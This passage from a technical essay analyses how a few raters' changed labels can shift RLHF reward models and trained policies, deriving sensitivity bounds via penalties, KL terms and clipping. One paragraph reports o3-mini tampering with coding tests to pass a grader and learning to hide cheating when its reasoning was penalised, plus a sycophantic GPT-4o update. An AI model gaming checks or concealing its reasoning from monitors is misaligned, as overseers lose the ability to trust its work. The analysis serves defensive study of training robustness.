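A company could instead try to use a strategyproof training method, one in which raters can't gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that maximising average reward isn't strategyproof. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about humour. Answer A scores 1/2 on each, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on humour. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 3/4, and the first rater gets 1/2. If the first rater also claims to dislike humour, the two raters' views on humour cancel. B then wins by 3/4 to 1/2, and the first rater gets 3/4.

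An alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons. Each function is a weighted sum of d known features. The method puts a margin of error around each fit, takes the median weight for each feature across raters, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward within those margins. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per rater. The constant of proportionality is larger if a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that training could produce.

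In the worst case, strategyproof training achieves only 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The method avoids this by assuming that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Language models may not satisfy this assumption, since it is hard to add detail to an answer without making it longer.

Performance also suffers. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of poor coverage, the welfare lost with k raters is at most about

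√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

With 10 features and 100 raters, the first term is 0.32. The second term falls to the same level only when every rater makes a million comparisons. Actual losses may be much smaller than this upper bound, but the bound is vacuous at 20 comparisons per rater.

One rater can have a large influence even when honesty is the best strategy. Suppose formality is one of the features, and 50 raters give it a weight of +1 while 50 give it −1. The 101st rater's weight is then the median. If the weights are exact and the features can vary independently, the best policy is as formal as possible when the median is positive and as informal as possible when it is negative. Changing the 101st rater's report from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore moves the policy from one extreme to the other. The rater has no reason to lie, because the honest report already produces the extreme they prefer.

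Strategyproofness also covers only one rater deviating at a time, not a group that coordinates. It doesn't protect against people who sincerely want a harmful model either, since they can report their preferences truthfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that use payments to elicit honest answers even when nobody can immediately check them. These schemes have the same limitation, because they affect what raters report but don't limit how far a report can move the model.

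For continuous rules, strategyproofness does limit the raters' combined influence. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) studies rules that take a point from each rater and return a point. A matrix for each rater describes how the result responds to a small change in that rater's report, and wherever these matrices exist, they add up to at most the identity matrix. If all the raters move their reports by the same small amount in the same direction, the result moves no further than they did. But one rater can have all of this influence, as when the rule always returns that rater's report.

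A rule can have both properties. Suppose a rater wants a single score to be as close as possible to their own vote. Under the regularised median, a rater whose vote is above the result already pulls it upwards with a full unit of force, so voting higher changes nothing and voting lower can only move the result further from what they want. This argument doesn't extend to Mehestan, where votes also affect other people's scales, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether Mehestan is strategyproof.

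### Chichilnisky's theorem

In 1980 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proved that for some kinds of preference, every reasonable way of combining them must sometimes jump. Suppose answers vary in length and formality, and each rater reports only the direction in which answers get better, as an angle on a circle. The theorem concerns rules with three properties:

- Continuity: a small change in the reports causes only a small change in the result.
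- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who submitted which report.
- Unanimity: if everyone reports the same direction, that direction is the result.

No rule for two or more raters has all three properties. For example, suppose a rule takes the direction halfway along the shorter arc between two raters. If one rater reports 0° and the other 179°, the result is 89.5°. If the second rater moves to 181°, the shorter arc is now on the other side of the circle, and the result jumps to 270.5°.

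The proof for two raters works by counting turns. Suppose that when the first rater's report goes once around the circle and the second stays still, the result goes around m times. By anonymity, the result also goes around m times if only the second report moves. If both reports go around together, the result makes 2m turns, because the joint movement can be smoothly deformed into one report moving after the other, and by continuity the number of turns, which is a whole number, can't change during the deformation. But unanimity requires the result to make exactly one turn, so 2m = 1, which is impossible for a whole number m.

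Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1983 that, under mild technical conditions, rules with all three properties exist for every number of raters exactly when the space of preferences is contractible. A space is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. A circle isn't contractible because it has a hole in the middle.

Having raters score each answer fills the hole, because they can then also report weak preferences or none at all. The possible score lists form an ordinary space, which shrinks to a single point as all the scores shrink to zero. In that space, the plain average has all three properties. If the two raters' directions are arrows of length 1 at 0° and 179°, their average has a length of only 0.009. When the second rater moves to 181°, the average arrow changes from pointing almost straight up to almost straight down, but its tip moves by less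 than 0.02. The jump returns if a later stage of the pipeline keeps only the average arrow's direction.

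## Fitting the reward model: how far changed labels can move it

A robust average of raters' scores can't score answers nobody has rated, so engineers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons instead. The usual Bradley-Terry fit has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Why plain fitting has no bound

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about the kettle and all of them choose A. The best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses, ln(100/0), which is infinite, so a larger gap always fits slightly better than the one training has reached. If a 101st rater then chooses B, that single vote reduces the best-fitting gap from infinity to ln(100/1), or about 4.6.

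A single vote also has more effect when the result is more lopsided. When one of 100 raters switches from B to A, the gap grows by 0.04 if the split was 50 to 50, and by 0.70 if it was 98 to 2. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, with a slope of 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so at large gaps a small change in the data can move the scores a long way. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that the loss is then no longer strongly convex. It therefore lacks the property that made the regularised median resilient. Earlier theory avoided the problem by assuming that all scores stay within a known limit, which Bong and Rinaldo consider unrealistic in many settings.

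A whole group of answers can also have infinite scores relative to the rest. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have each beaten the other, and A and B have won every comparison against C and D. No single answer is undefeated, but the gap between the two pairs still grows without limit. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved that a unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every division of the answers into two groups, each group contains an answer that has beaten one in the other group. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) proves that this condition suffices by showing that, when it holds, the loss tends to infinity whenever the gaps do, so the loss must have a minimum at finite gaps.

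With enough comparisons, honest data usually meet this condition. Bong and Rinaldo give a number of comparisons above which it fails with probability at most 2/√d for d answers, or 2% for 10,000 answers. But their theorem assumes that the labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't cover a coordinated group that chooses its labels. If an answer has lost only once, changing that one label makes its score infinite.

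Preference datasets for language models often fail the condition from the start, because many answers appear in only one comparison and the winner of such a comparison has never lost. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) finds that, on such data, DPO's loss keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. A larger β slows this but doesn't change the limit. In practice engineers stop training early, which keeps the scores finite but makes them depend on when training stopped.

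*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the same failure in reward models, where predicted probabilities converge to 1, and adds a penalty that restores a finite optimum. A simpler quadratic penalty also restores one, and it allows a short proof that bounds how far changed labels can move the rewards.

### A penalty that gives a bound

Give each answer a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector φ(x, y), with length at most 1. The features might measure politeness or level of detail, or they might come from a language model that no longer changes. A linear reward model computes

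r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

where w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For comparison i, let zᵢ be the chosen answer's feature vector minus the rejected one's. Its length is at most 2, and the score gap is w · zᵢ. With n comparisons and a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

J(w) = (1/n) Σ −log σ(w · zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a quadratic penalty in the same way when it fits Bradley-Terry scores to a coding agent's attempts at a task.

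*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) proves a general sensitivity bound for penalised fitting and uses it to protect the privacy of training data. The argument for flipped labels has three steps.

The gradient of J is the vector of its slopes with respect to each weight. Comparison i contributes −σ(−w · zᵢ) zᵢ / n to it. Flipping the label replaces zᵢ with −zᵢ, so the contribution becomes σ(w · zᵢ) zᵢ / n. Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1 for every m, the difference is zᵢ/n, which has length at most 2/n. Flipping k labels therefore changes the gradient by at most 2k/n, whatever the weights are.

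**The weights.** The logistic loss is convex, and the penalty contributes λw to the gradient. For any two lists of weights u and v, it follows that

(∇J(u) − ∇J(v)) · (u − v) ≥ λ‖u − v‖²

where ∇J is the gradient. Let w be the minimum before the flips and w′ the minimum after them. The old gradient is zero at w. The new gradient is zero at w′, so the old one has length at most 2k/n there. Setting u = w′ and v = w gives

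λ‖w′ − w‖² ≤ ∇J(w′) · (w′ − w) ≤ (2k/n)‖w′ − w‖

and dividing by λ‖w′ − w‖ gives

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2k/(nλ)

An answer's reward changes by (w′ − w) · φ(x, y). The feature vector has length at most 1, so the reward also changes by at most 2k/(nλ).

In the running example, five raters with a cap of 20 comparisons each can flip k = 100 of n = 100,000 labels. With λ = 0.01, no reward moves by more than

2 × 100 / (100,000 × 0.01) = 0.2

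This bound covers every answer, including those nobody has compared. The gap between two answers' rewards can change by up to 0.4, so the reward model's estimated probability that A beats B could rise from 50% to at most 60%.

The worst case comes close to this limit. Suppose all 100 labels concern a rare prompt whose two answers, A and B, have opposite feature vectors of length 1, and no other comparison involves that feature. If every label favours B, A's reward is −0.09. When the five raters flip all the labels, it rises to 0.09. That is a change of 0.18, so a much smaller bound would need extra assumptions about the data.

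Someone who can replace whole comparisons, including the prompts and answers, instead of only flipping labels can change the gradient by up to 4/n per comparison, which doubles the bound to 0.4. The bound for adding k comparisons is 4k/((n + k)λ). If the five raters add 2,000 comparisons each, this comes to 36, which is vacuous because at λ = 0.01 no reward can move by more than 23.6, even if the entire dataset changes. This limit holds because J equals ln 2 when all weights are zero, so the penalty at the minimum can't exceed ln 2, which keeps every reward between −11.8 and 11.8.

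### What the penalty costs

At λ = 0.001, the bound for 100 flips rises from 0.2 to 2. The gap between two rewards could then change by 4, enough to move the reward model's estimate from 50% to 98%. Raising λ tightens the bound but pulls all rewards towards zero, and the rewards based on the fewest comparisons shrink most.

For example, suppose 99,900 comparisons each set a formal answer against an informal one, and raters choose the formal one 73% of the time. The other 100 comparisons concern a rare prompt, and everyone chooses A. Within each pair the feature vectors are opposite and have length 1, and the two sets of comparisons have no features in common. Minimising J gives these results:

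| λ | Largest reward shift from 100 flips | Estimate for the formal answer (73% chose it) | Estimate for A on the rare prompt (100% chose it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 73.0% | 93.4% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 72.8% | 54.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 70.8% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 61.4% | 50.0% |

A penalty of 0.01 hardly affects the common preference, but on the rare prompt it reduces the predicted probability of a unanimous preference to slightly above 50%. Average accuracy over the whole dataset would barely show this, because the rare prompt accounts for only 0.1% of the comparisons.

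Engineers normally keep the λ that best predicts held-out comparisons, but the bound for a fixed λ doesn't cover that choice. To address this, Chaudhuri and colleagues train a model with each candidate λ on a separate part of the data, then select one at random in a way that limits how much any record can affect the selection. Because each model sees only part of the data, the method needs considerably more of it.

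### Comparisons on a scale

In some interfaces, people rate how much better one answer is than another. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) extends the Bradley-Terry model to such graded comparisons. In this model each answer has its own score, and the penalty comes from a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data. The prior is that each score comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance V. The most probable scores are then those that minimise the total loss plus the sum of the squared scores divided by 2V.

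A small prior variance is therefore a strong penalty. Because this formula uses the total loss and J uses the average, V corresponds to 1/(nλ). For example, λ = 0.01 with 100,000 comparisons is equivalent to V = 0.001. As a company collects more honest comparisons, the bound for 100 flips shrinks if λ is fixed but stays the same if V is fixed.

Their resilience theorem covers adding, removing or changing a comparison. Each such edit moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most

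4√2 · r_max · V

where r_max is the largest value that a comparison can take. A comparison directly affects the loss through only two answers. For each of them, the slope changes by at most 2r_max, because the reported value and the value the model expects both lie between −r_max and r_max. The combined change in the gradient is at most 2√2 · r_max, and strong convexity turns this into a limit on the scores. The proof uses a looser inequality for that last step than Chaudhuri and colleagues do, and theirs would halve the constant.

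The theorem requires comparisons to lie on a bounded scale. Fageot and colleagues prove that resilience fails in a version with Gaussian comparisons, which can take any value. If there is a single comparison of value r between two answers, and all variances equal 1, the winner's score is r/3, so a rater who enters 3 million gives it a score of 1 million. Tournesol fits each user's scores with a bounded model from this family, and its scale has 21 positions. A company that lets raters type in any number would have to cut off extreme values before fitting.

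A mild penalty may not reduce accuracy. In a simulation with 500 answers and about 20% of all pairs compared, Fageot and colleagues found a slightly smaller error with a weak penalty than with none. The simulated raters followed the fitted model exactly, so results with real raters are likely to be less favorable.

### Adding features and ratings

A reward model that gives each answer a separate score learns nothing about answers that nobody has compared. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models that can score these answers from their features. Such models can violate monotonicity, the property that choosing A over B never lowers A's score. Suppose the only feature is length, A is a medium answer with a value of 0.5, and B is a long one with a value of 1. A vote for A reduces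 the weight on length, so both scores fall, and B's falls twice as far. A's score rises relative to B's but falls relative to that of a very short answer that wasn't in the comparison. The paper identifies conditions on the features that guarantee monotonicity, and its experiments show that monotonicity often fails without them.

A rater who wants to help A can end up hurting it. This doesn't affect a sensitivity bound, which limits the size of a change but not its direction.

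SCoRa, the feature-based scoring method in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treats a rating as a comparison between the answer and an imaginary one. It learns the imaginary answer's score, called the threshold, from the data. Combining ratings with comparisons can help. In one simulation where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, splitting a budget between them raised a weighted correlation with the true scores from about 0.6 to over 0.9.

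For SCoRa, each added, removed or changed judgement moves the weights by a distance of at most

4 × (larger prior variance) × (largest judgement value) × (longest feature vector, or 1 if that is greater)

The weights and the threshold each have a prior variance. Suppose both variances are 0.001, judgements lie between −1 and 1, and no feature vector is longer than 1. The constant is then 0.004, so 100 edits can move a score by at most 0.4. If the threshold's variance is 1 instead, the constant rises to 4, even though the penalty on the weights hasn't changed. The proof relies on strong convexity in every direction, so the weaker penalty determines the bound. A company that tightens only one penalty may gain no guarantee.

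### Algorithmic stability

Statisticians use the same kind of bound to explain why a model that fits its training data also works on new data. Bousquet and Elisseeff formalised uniform stability in 2002. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any possible example by at most s.

The bound on the weights gives such a constant. With n = 100,000 and λ = 0.01, replacing one comparison moves the weights by at most 0.004, so any score gap moves by at most 0.008. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, so the loss on any comparison also changes by at most 0.008. This agrees with the formula in *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), 2L²κ²/(nλ), where L is the largest slope of the loss (here 1) and κ is the greatest length of a data vector (here 2).

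Uniform stability limits overfitting because a model that hardly depends on any one training example has nearly the same loss on that example as it would if the example were new. If the comparisons are independent draws from the same source, the expected loss on new comparisons is at most 0.008 above the expected training loss. A stable reward model can still be wrong, however, because it can learn the raters' shared habits.

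Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply uniform stability to policy training. They analyze how much the result changes when a training prompt is replaced. Their analysis doesn't cover changed labels, because they assume that the true reward of every answer is available during training and so include no raters.

They also assume that the true reward is linear in fixed features of bounded length, and that the policy has the matching closed form. Their main assumption, coverage, is that the training prompts capture every answer's features almost completely, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n for n prompts. Under these conditions they prove that replacing one prompt changes the training objective on any prompt by order 1/√n. The trained policy falls short of the best one by a similar amount, apart from logarithmic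 factors, and the rate doesn't depend on the number of features.

These results hold for exact solutions of the training problem. Li and colleagues also analyse gradient ascent, which approaches a solution in small steps. Their bounds require about n² steps to match the rate for exact solutions if each step uses all n prompts, and about n⁴ if each step uses one prompt at random. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, n² is about a billion and n⁴ is nearly a billion billion. Training may well converge much faster, but their proof doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues also warn that people who apply the guarantees to safety-critical systems could underestimate alignment errors if real preferences aren't linear.

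### Exact minimum, convex loss, fixed features

The bound of 0.2 assumes that both runs reach their exact minimums, but real training stops only near them. If training stops where the gradient has length g, strong convexity puts the weights within g/λ of the minimum, so the bound on the difference between two runs grows by 2g/λ. At λ = 0.01, a gradient of 0.001 adds 0.2, as much as the 100 flipped labels, while a gradient of 0.00005 adds 0.01. Engineers who know λ can measure the gradient at the end of each run and calculate this addition.

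The bound grows with the square of the feature vectors' length, which is also easy to measure. One factor of length comes from the gradient and the other from the reward, so vectors of length up to 10 make the bound 100 times larger. Dividing every vector by 10 brings the bound back to 0.2, but it affects the fitted rewards exactly as multiplying λ by 100 would.

Convexity and fixed features are harder to guarantee. Lambert notes that the layer that outputs the score is often linear. If engineers freeze the rest of the language model and train only that layer, with a quadratic penalty, the model's final internal states serve as fixed features and the proof applies. If they train the whole network, the labels change the features as well as the weights, and the loss is no longer convex. It can have many minimums, and a few changed labels could make training settle in a different one. A quadratic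 penalty of ordinary strength doesn't repair the proof, because it guarantees strong convexity only when the rest of the loss is already convex.

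## From reward to behaviour: when a small reward change flips the policy

The penalty limits how far changed labels can move the reward model, so five raters who flip all 100 of their labels can shift any answer's reward by at most 0.2. The effect on the model's answers depends on how policy training uses the rewards. If training picks the answer with the highest reward, a change of 0.002 can reverse the model's behaviour.

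### Why choosing the best answer is discontinuous

Suppose the reward model gives 1.000 to an answer that recommends descaling a kettle with vinegar, and 0.999 to one that recommends citric acid. A policy that maximises reward alone always recommends vinegar. If the reward for citric acid rises by 0.002, the policy always recommends citric acid. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is 1, the largest possible. The closer the two rewards are, the smaller the change needed to flip the policy, so the step from reward to policy has no finite Lipschitz constant.

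The highest available reward has only risen from 1.000 to 1.001. In general, if no answer's reward moves by more than δ, the highest reward can't move by more than δ either, because no answer can now score more than δ above the old maximum and the old best answer still scores within δ of it. The new choice scores at most 2δ below the old maximum under the old rewards.

This is not reassuring, because rewards don't capture everything people care about. A company that sells citric acid, for example, cares a great deal about which of the two answers appears, even though the reward model scores them almost equally.

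In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves general versions of both results for a model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The best achievable value changes continuously with the reward. The policy does too, as long as the best choice is unique for the current reward function and all nearby ones. At a tie the policy can jump, even if it chooses at random among the tied options. If ten options tie and a tiny change favours one of them, the policy goes from choosing each with 10% probability to always choosing that one, a distance of 0.9.

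A reward model that outputs decimals rarely produces an exact tie. Rule-based rewards produce them constantly, because every correct answer earns 1 and every incorrect one earns 0. But a near-tie is enough to flip the policy if the reward change is larger than the gap between the two rewards.

### Xu's perturbation experiments

Xu also trained three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, starting from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general requests, and each class had its own reward model. Model-1 and Model-2 used the same mix of prompts and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports large differences between Model-1 and each of the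 other two on safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data.

These experiments suggest the pipeline is sensitive, but they don't measure its gain. Xu doesn't say how much the modification changed the safety scores, so we can't divide the change in behaviour by the change in reward. The 200 prompts were few, but they lay on the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, where they may have had an unusually large effect. Xu describes only one model per condition, and two runs with identical rewards can differ because training involves random sampling. Two training frameworks gave comparable final performance, which is some evidence that chance played a small part. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic quantitative tests.

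For most of the other evidence, Xu reinterprets published incidents. OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests in coding tasks when the grader checked only whether the tests passed, and its rate of cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. In a related experiment, penalizing reasoning that revealed cheating taught the model to hide the cheating. Training Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics from 13.6% to 28.4% but lowered the share of answers that met all the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu's introduction also mentions the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

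None of these cases tests the theorem, which concerns arbitrarily small reward changes. Replacing a grader may change the rewards a lot, and even a smooth system would respond strongly to a large change. Xu concedes that nobody knows the size of the change in the cheating-penalty experiment. In another of Xu's cases, developers controlled the length of a model's reasoning with a penalty of 0.0003 per token. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 0.3, which is large when a correct answer earns only 1.

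### How randomness restores a bound

The jump disappears if training also rewards the policy for remaining random. Entropy, the average of −log π, measures this randomness and is highest when all options are equally likely. Xu adds a bonus of α times the entropy and proves that, after any text so far, the two policies' choices of next token satisfy

total variation distance ≤ δ / (2α(1 − γ))

Here δ is the largest change in the reward for any one token. The discount γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one.

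The theorem also covers a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states in its first lemma that −KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref. A KL penalty of strength β is therefore an entropy bonus of strength β plus an extra reward of β log π_ref. Changing the labels doesn't affect that extra reward if both runs start from the same reference model, so Xu's bound applies with α = β.

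The factor 1 − γ makes Xu's bound weak when γ is close to 1. The bound allows the reward of every token to change by δ, so the total change can reach δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.2 and α = 1, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. The last two values are vacuous. Engineers usually train language models with no discount (γ = 1), and the bound grows without limit as γ approaches that value.

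Even a small bound per token would barely constrain complete answers. If the choice of each token could shift by 0.01, the shifts over a 500-token answer could add up to 5, which is again vacuous.

### Treating a whole answer as one choice

Reward models for human preferences don't normally score each token. In the usual arrangement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score arrives once, at the end of the answer, while training spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. The reward for a 500-token answer therefore changes by at most 0.2 in total. Without a discount, the penalties on the tokens also add up to the penalty on the complete answer, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Training is then equivalent to making one choice from an enormous list of complete answers, and the exact solution from earlier applies:

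π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the shift changes the rewards from r to r′, with no answer moving by more than δ, and the best policy from π to π′. The reference model cancels when one policy is divided by the other:

π′(y|x) / π(y|x) = exp((r′(x, y) − r(x, y))/β) · Z(x)/Z′(x)

The exponential is at most exp(δ/β). Z and Z′ are sums over the same answers, and no term shrinks by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), so Z/Z′ is also at most exp(δ/β). The shift can therefore multiply any answer's probability by at most

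exp(2δ/β)

and, by the same argument, can divide it by no more than that.

The bound on total variation distance comes from the odds. Take any set of answers, and let p be the probability that the policy gives an answer from it. The odds p/(1 − p) are the total weight π_ref · exp(r/β) inside the set, divided by the total weight outside it. The shift can raise the first total by a factor of exp(δ/β) and lower the second by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds rises by at most 2δ/β. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so the probability rises most when the log-odds go from −δ/β to δ/β. The increase is then

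σ(δ/β) − σ(−δ/β) = tanh(δ/(2β))

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to its input for small values and never exceeds 1. For small changes the gain is therefore about 1/(2β).

This is a special case of a theorem by Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*. They prove that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most tanh(H/4), where H is the difference between the logarithms of the largest and smallest ratios of the probabilities the distributions give to the same event. Here H is at most 2δ/β. They also show that some pairs of distributions reach the tanh(H/4) bound, so no tighter bound in terms of H holds without further assumptions.

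The number of possible answers doesn't appear in either bound. This matters because the probability of a complete answer can be astronomically small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The proof requires δ to hold for every answer, not just on average. Suppose the policy gives an answer one time in a million, and only that answer's reward changes, rising by 2. The average change in reward is 0.000002. At β = 0.1, however, the answer's odds grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, and the new policy gives it 99.8% of the time. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues study the general danger that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that falls far short of the best one.

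### From five raters to the model's answers

The penalised linear reward model does give a bound for every answer, δ = 2k/(nλ), where k is the number of flipped labels, n the number of comparisons and λ the strength of the penalty on the weights. Substituting it into the two policy bounds gives a guarantee from labels to behaviour:

total variation distance ≤ tanh(k/(nλβ))

factor for any answer ≤ exp(4k/(nλβ))

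In the running example, k = 100, n = 100,000 and λ = 0.01, so δ is 0.2. The limits then depend only on β:

| β | Total variation distance, at most | Any answer's probability multiplied by, at most | New probability of a one-in-a-million answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 in a million |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.5 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 22,000 | 2.2% |

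The raters can come close to these limits. Suppose they supply all 100 comparisons on a rare prompt with two opposite answers, as in the previous worst case, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. If they flip their labels from B to A, the probability of A rises from 45% to 55% at β = 1, and from 14% to 86% at β = 0.1. The distances are 0.09 and 0.72, compared with limits of 0.10 and 0.76.

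The factor is most useful for rare harm, because a limit on distance hardly constrains it. If a model gives about 10 dangerous answers in ten million conversations, the shift could raise that to 15 at β = 1, or to about 546 at β = 0.1. The same factor applies to the combined probability of all dangerous answers, however many ways they can be worded.

The factor reaches its full value only if the dangerous answers gain 0.2 in reward while practically all other answers lose 0.2. If the other rewards stay the same, the factor is at most exp(δ/β), which is 1.2 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.1. A company that could prove from its features that the other rewards stay the same would have a much better guarantee against rare harm.

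### When training rescales the rewards

The one-choice bounds fail if training rescales the rewards before using them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, samples several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) that when the group has two answers, the results are +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so a reward gap of 0.001 has the same effect as a gap of 1.

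The jump at a tie therefore returns despite the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and β is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used software library. Solving their equations for groups of two gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 98%, however small its lead. If a tiny reward change reverses the order, that answer's probability falls to 2%. Vojnovic and Yun show that removing the division by the standard deviation and penalising the ordinary KL divergence restores the exact solution used above, and with it the two bounds.

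Xu also used group normalisation to train the three models, with eight answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Even without the normalisation, a coefficient that small would let a reward change of 0.001 move the policy by up to 0.46. Large differences between the models are therefore unsurprising, and could come from either a steep but continuous response or a true jump.

### Larger β, clipped rewards and early stopping

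Raising β is the most direct remedy, because both bounds depend on δ/β. The earlier example of a complete claim limited the total variation distance to at most 0.02 for the same five raters. With λ = 0.01, that requires β = 5. But if raters choose formal answers over informal ones 73% of the time, and the reference model gives both equally often, a policy trained at β = 5 gives the formal answer only 55% of the time. The company would make little use of the 100,000 comparisons it paid for. A large β also preserves the reference model's faults, since correcting them requires moving away from it.

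Experiments show a similar trade-off. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) compares ways of dividing an answer's reward among its sentences and tokens. It found that a tighter KL constraint made training more stable under every method but made the gains more conservative, and that some methods remained less stable than others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pulls the policy towards a single outcome. A KL penalty opposes that pull without removing it, so its strength needs careful tuning.

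Reward clipping replaces any reward above a limit c with c, and any reward below −c with −c. It can't increase the difference between two rewards, so a shift of 0.2 remains at most 0.2. Clipping is more useful when the bound on the labels is vacuous, as it was when the five raters added 2,000 comparisons each. Whatever the raters do, the trained policy gives any answer at most exp(2c/β) times the probability that the reference model gives it. With c = 1 and β = 1, that factor is 7.4, so an answer that the reference model gives once in a million times stays below 8 in a million. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million, which is too large to offer any protection.

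Clipping gives all answers above the limit the same reward, so the policy no longer favours the better ones among them. With a KL penalty, it produces these answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model. Without one, clipping creates exact ties, which add places where the policy can jump. As with β, the company must fix the limits before it studies the comparisons, or the proof must cover that choice.

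Some theoretical evidence suggests that clipping need not ruin average quality. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) analyses RLHF with clipped rewards when users have different preferences. It compares users' average utility under the trained policy with the best achievable average. If raters compare answers drawn from the reference model's distribution, RLHF's worst-case ratio between these two averages is optimal up to a constant factor. This result concerns average utility, so it doesn't limit how far a few raters can move the policy.

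Early stopping works by keeping the policy close to where it started. In a toy model with two answers, each with one adjustable number, the log-odds grow by at most half the reward gap per unit of training. If the answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.001, the better answer has a probability of at most 50.25% after 20 units. Unlimited training without a KL penalty would raise it to 100%. Stopping early removes the jump in this example, but a language model's answers share billions of parameters, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

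A cruder guarantee holds for any model. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If engineers stop both runs before the average KL divergence from the reference model exceeds 0.02, each policy is within 0.1 of the reference model on average, so the two are within 0.2 of each other. The guarantee no longer rules anything out once the KL limit reaches 0.5, which is only 0.001 per token for a 500-token answer. It also bounds only the average distance over prompts.

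### What happens short of the optimum

The bounds from tanh and exp hold only at the exact optimum, which training may not reach. PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, only approximately optimises the objective, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. Some implementations also clip the log-ratios they use to estimate the KL penalty, which is different from clipping rewards. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), clipping the log-ratios reduces noise but changes the objective in a way that more data doesn't correct.

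The earlier derivation of the best policy lets us bound the effect of an incomplete run. On any prompt, the objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best one. If the shortfall is ε, Pinsker's inequality puts the trained policy within √(ε/(2β)) of the best one. At β = 1, a shortfall of 0.02 puts it within 0.1. If both runs fall short by that much, the upper bound on the distance between their policies rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

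The limit on rare answers weakens far more. At β = 1, a policy with a shortfall of 0.02 could give a one-in-a-million answer nearly 3 times in 1,000, while the guarantee for the exact optimum allowed only 1.5 in a million after the shift. Engineers also cannot check the shortfall directly, because the maximum depends on Z(x), which nobody can compute.

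## What changed feedback does to real language models

When the features are fixed, the loss is convex and training reaches the minimum, the bounds cover the whole pipeline, from five raters' labels to the model's answers. None of these conditions holds when engineers train a whole network, and the general theorems that still apply give bounds too loose to use. We therefore need experiments to learn how far a group of raters can move such a model.

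### What breaks when the whole network learns

A network's loss can have many minimums. For a simple example, take one weight w and the loss

(w² − 1)² + t·w

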